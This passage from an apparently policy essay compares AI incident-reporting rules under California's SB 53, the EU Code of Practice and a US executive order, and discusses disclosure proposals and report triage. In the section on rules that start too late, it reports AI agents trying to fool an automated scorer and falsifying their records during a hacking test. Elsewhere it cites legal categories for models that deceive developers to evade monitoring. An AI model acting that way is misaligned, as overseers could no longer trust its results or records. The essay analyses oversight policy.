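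| **EU Code of Practice** | Companies that signed it | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Signatories promise not to retaliate against staff who inform the authorities | Fines under the AI Act |
| **Executive Order 14409** | Nobody has to | Access to models with advanced hacking abilities, for the US government | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access | Confidentiality and security terms | None |

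The two-week notice under Article 52 is a routine notice in the sense used here. Providers must send it once a model reaches the threshold, or once they know that it will, even if they think the model is harmless. Officials can easily believe such a notice, but they learn little from it about whether the model is dangerous.

The Code requires companies to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analysing the cause within 60 days of its resolution. SB 53 also lets developers amend their reports. A company that can correct its first account has less reason to wait until it knows everything, as OpenAI did over Medicare.

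The Code calls for more outside checking than the American state laws do. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories should bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model unless it counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access, and they may need a version of the model with minimal safeguards. SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law firm ZwillGen notes that an earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a report within 72 hours of an incident.

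### What happens to a developer that lies

California's SB 53 forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models". This covers exaggeration as well as concealment, so a company that invented a catastrophic danger for publicity would break the law. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects honest false alarms.

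In the ban, "catastrophic risk" means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer can therefore exaggerate smaller dangers without breaking the ban. The ban also doesn't stop a company from exaggerating the dangers of a competitor's model.

California's maximum fine is also small, at $1 million per violation. If hiding a test result is worth $50 million to a developer and the chance of discovery is 10 percent, a fine has to exceed $500 million to make hiding it unprofitable. The EU's maximum for a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion is $600 million, which is just enough. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving incomplete information in response to a request, so officials can press for details missing from an incident notice.

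The executive order has no penalties of its own, but knowingly lying to US officials about a material fact in an official matter is already a federal crime. A developer that volunteers a false warning to the NSA therefore takes a legal risk, and it would take much less risk by not approaching the agency.

SB 53 may do more to make warnings believable by holding developers to their own promises. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. California's attorney general can seek a fine if the developer breaks it, so a promise in the framework to withhold any model that fails a certain test resembles the tied-hands signals described earlier. But the developer writes the framework itself, and can later weaken the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. An official should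 therefore check which version applied when the developer gave its warning.

### What confidentiality changes

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which leaves less reason to exaggerate them for publicity. The state can still share the reports with the federal government. The law also requires public statements about risk, which officials can compare with the private reports.

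SB 53 also gives employees some protection, so they have less need to stay anonymous than the staff who spoke to Axios. An employee who manages catastrophic risks can go to the state attorney general or a federal authority if she has reasonable cause to believe that her employer poses a specific and substantial danger. Her employer may not retaliate, and the public can't get her report through a records request, so officials can know who she is and what she has seen without disclosing it. The provision covers disclosures to the authorities and within the company, but it does not mention journalists.

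### A coordinator between finders and defenders

Two proposals from 2024 go beyond the present rules by setting out what should happen to a warning after somebody sends it. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapt a practice from computer security, in which researchers report a flaw privately so that others can repair it before attackers learn of it. They developed the scheme through interviews with 66 experts. It deals with "dual-use" capabilities, which can serve both attack and defence, and works as follows:

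1. A finder discovers that a model can do something dangerous. The finder may be the developer, a hired evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports this to a coordinator, preferably a government office, and to the developer if it is someone else.
3. The coordinator sorts the report by type and urgency and passes it to the agency responsible for that kind of danger.
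4. The agency verifies the finding, while the developer tightens its security and restricts the model.
5. Agencies and companies repair whatever is at risk before the capability becomes widely known.

Defenders have time to act as long as attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case much like the later story of Mythos Preview. A company discovers during training that its model is far better than earlier ones at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who alerts CISA, and CISA verifies the result. The government and the company then use the model to find and repair flaws. When an adversary attacks with a similar model a year later, it achieves very little.

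The warning in the invented case is believable mainly because CISA can check it immediately, which it could not do with the real Mythos Preview.

The executive order created a similar but narrower system, a clearinghouse that the Treasury had 30 days to form with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. According to the Federal Register, the clearinghouse finds and validates software flaws and coordinates repairs. If a developer announces that its model has found thousands of flaws, the clearinghouse could confirm them one at a time. It has no instructions for handling a developer's report that its own staff cannot control a model.

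### Sharing bad news with competitors too

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) focus on who should receive which information in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, which would be subject to such a scheme. A developer would first record how it builds and uses its models, what risks and harms it has found, and what it does about them. Only the government would receive the information about building and use, because competitors could exploit it. The information about risks, harms and responses would also go to other developers and to independent experts, who would advise officials on what the reports mean and what to ask for next.

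The reports would include near misses, which current American rules largely don't cover. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it sent its own, which would reduce the temptation to use competitors' findings and share nothing.

Developers and experts could receive reports without the sender's name, to protect reputations, while the government would know who sent them. Officials could then judge a warning by the sender's record, which safety analysts can't do with anonymous aviation reports. Kolt and colleagues admit that readers may still recognise a developer from the tests it describes.

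They also suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. With a deposit, unlike a fine, nobody has to collect the money after a dispute begins. But somebody still has to detect bad faith, and a developer that expects to be caught one time in ten would need to deposit ten times what it could gain by cheating.

Kolt and colleagues raise the objection that a developer that must disclose its safety tests may run less rigorous ones. SB 53 has a similar problem because its 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that searches its records thoroughly takes on duties that a careless competitor avoids. Kolt and colleagues favour legal protection for companies that report, which would reduce the incentive to avoid looking for incidents.

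### One warning on two routes

Suppose that on March 1 a large Californian developer discovers that an unreleased model can take over the control systems of water utilities. The developer plans to release the model to selected business partners on April 15 and to the public on May 1.

Under SB 53 the developer doesn't have to tell the state anything on March 1. Critical safety incidents come in four kinds, and three of them require actual harm:

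- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

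The water-utility model has done none of these things. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger.

Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The developer could mention its finding there, though it might argue that the finding falls outside the summary because the danger comes from future customers. Even if the developer included it, the summary could arrive after the public release.

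The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by April 15, the first firm deadline, because giving a model to partners for their own use counts as deployment. Officials could therefore learn of the danger 45 days after the developer did, from a web page that attackers can also read. Officials would have the developer's conclusions, but SB 53 gives them no right to test the model.

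If an outsider found the same ability and reported it to California, the state would have even less obligation to respond. The Office of Emergency Services "shall" review developers' incident reports but only "may" review those from members of the public.

On the federal route, the developer can ask the government on March 1 whether the model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA would then assess the model's hacking abilities with the classified benchmark. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access from March 16, 30 days before the partners get it. Specialists could try the attack on a copy of a utility's systems and run the same test on older models, which nobody did before the Fable 5 order.

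The NSA's answer could also come late, because the order sets no deadline for it. The detailed framework, which the government did not publish, may set one. If the answer is late, the developer can keep to its schedule. Even if an official believes the warning, they can't use the framework to stop the release, because the order creates no licensing power.

A developer may also decide not to ask. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it sets up a substantial system for reviewing models before release. The Fable 5 affair showed companies that officials can turn to export controls if a model alarms them. A company may still prefer to have the NSA test its model early, since a favourable result would be useful if a competitor later complained.

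If the developer had found that its model could help make a biological weapon, the federal route would be less suitable, because the benchmark covers only hacking. The developer could still go to CAISI. To have its warning taken seriously, a developer would do best to use every route, starting with the one where officials can test the model.

### Rules that start too late

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much reporting depends on the definition of an incident. As far as anyone knows, the attack injured nobody, and there is no sign that it caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage. The agents tried to fool the automated scorer and falsified some of their records during a test of hacking, not deception. The fourth category might therefore apply, but only if their behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could defend either answer, and the public might never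 learn which one they chose, because a report would be confidential.

Under this definition, SB 53 would apparently not require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights even if the thieves used the model to steal $900 million, provided nobody was hurt. The part of the law that protects employees has a wider definition, which covers a theft of weights that causes any loss of property. The EU Code is better here because signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

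Lawmakers could write a reporting duty that starts before any harm occurs, but they would need a threshold that developers can't easily dispute. Computing power is one such threshold because officials can check it against chip purchases and electricity use, but it is only loosely related to danger. Officials care about dangerous abilities, but a developer can dispute whether a model has them. The NSA's benchmark partly avoids this problem because the government sets the threshold and applies it, but the developer decides whether to take the test.

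From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify these definitions. The review doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident, where developers have the most room for interpretation.

### Too many reports and too few people to check them

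A broader duty would bring more reports to read. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. CAISI, which also has to test models, has a total budget of about $10 million.

At 1,000 reports a year, the 15 employees would have fewer than four working days in total for each report. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent 18 working days between them at OpenAI's offices on that incident. A coordinator of this size could sort reports and send them to the right agency, but it could not test many of the claims itself. If the agencies lacked testers too, a developer could expect most of its statements to go unchecked.

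O'Brien and colleagues expect vague rules to make companies report too much if they fear punishment for silence, and too little if they doubt their legal protection. They cite the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting online child sexual abuse material, as a service that has struggled with the volume of reports.

Extra reports can keep an office from investigating the serious ones. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 20 are serious, and can investigate 200. If it chose at random, it would investigate 4 of the serious ones on average. If it instead read a short form for each report first, it might mark 80 percent of the serious reports and 15 percent of the others as urgent. It would then have 163 urgent reports, 16 of them serious, and could investigate them all.

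Now suppose that nervous lawyers send in 4,000 more reports, none of them serious. The same sorting marks 763 reports as urgent. The office can still investigate only 200, so it reaches about 4 of the 20 serious ones, as few as when it chose at random from the original 1,000. To reach as many serious reports as it did before the extra ones arrived, it would need almost four times as many investigators or much better sorting.

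Defensive reports also make each report less believable. In the example, the share of serious reports falls from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. An official who doesn't know why a company reported can't tell a real concern from a precaution by its lawyers. A form with fields for a probability, the test results behind it and a comparison with other models would help her, as would a shared severity scale like the one Anthropic drafted after the Fable 5 dispute. SB 53 requires the form to cover only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

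O'Brien and colleagues would also give trusted reporters, including AI companies and known experts, an electronic signature that marks their reports as high priority. This makes sense if their reports are usually better, but it favours the companies with the strongest reasons to play down their own problems. An unknown researcher or a frightened employee may send a more important report, which would have to wait behind the signed ones. The office could check for this by investigating a random sample of reports without the signature, and change the order of the queue if they often turned out to be serious.

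California is unlikely to receive a flood of incident reports under its present law, because so few events qualify. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the due date for the first annual report on incidents reviewed by the Office of Emergency Services. The report will combine the incidents and omit the developers' names. If it covers hardly any incidents, readers won't know whether the models behaved well, the developers failed to look for incidents, or the incidents fell outside the definition.
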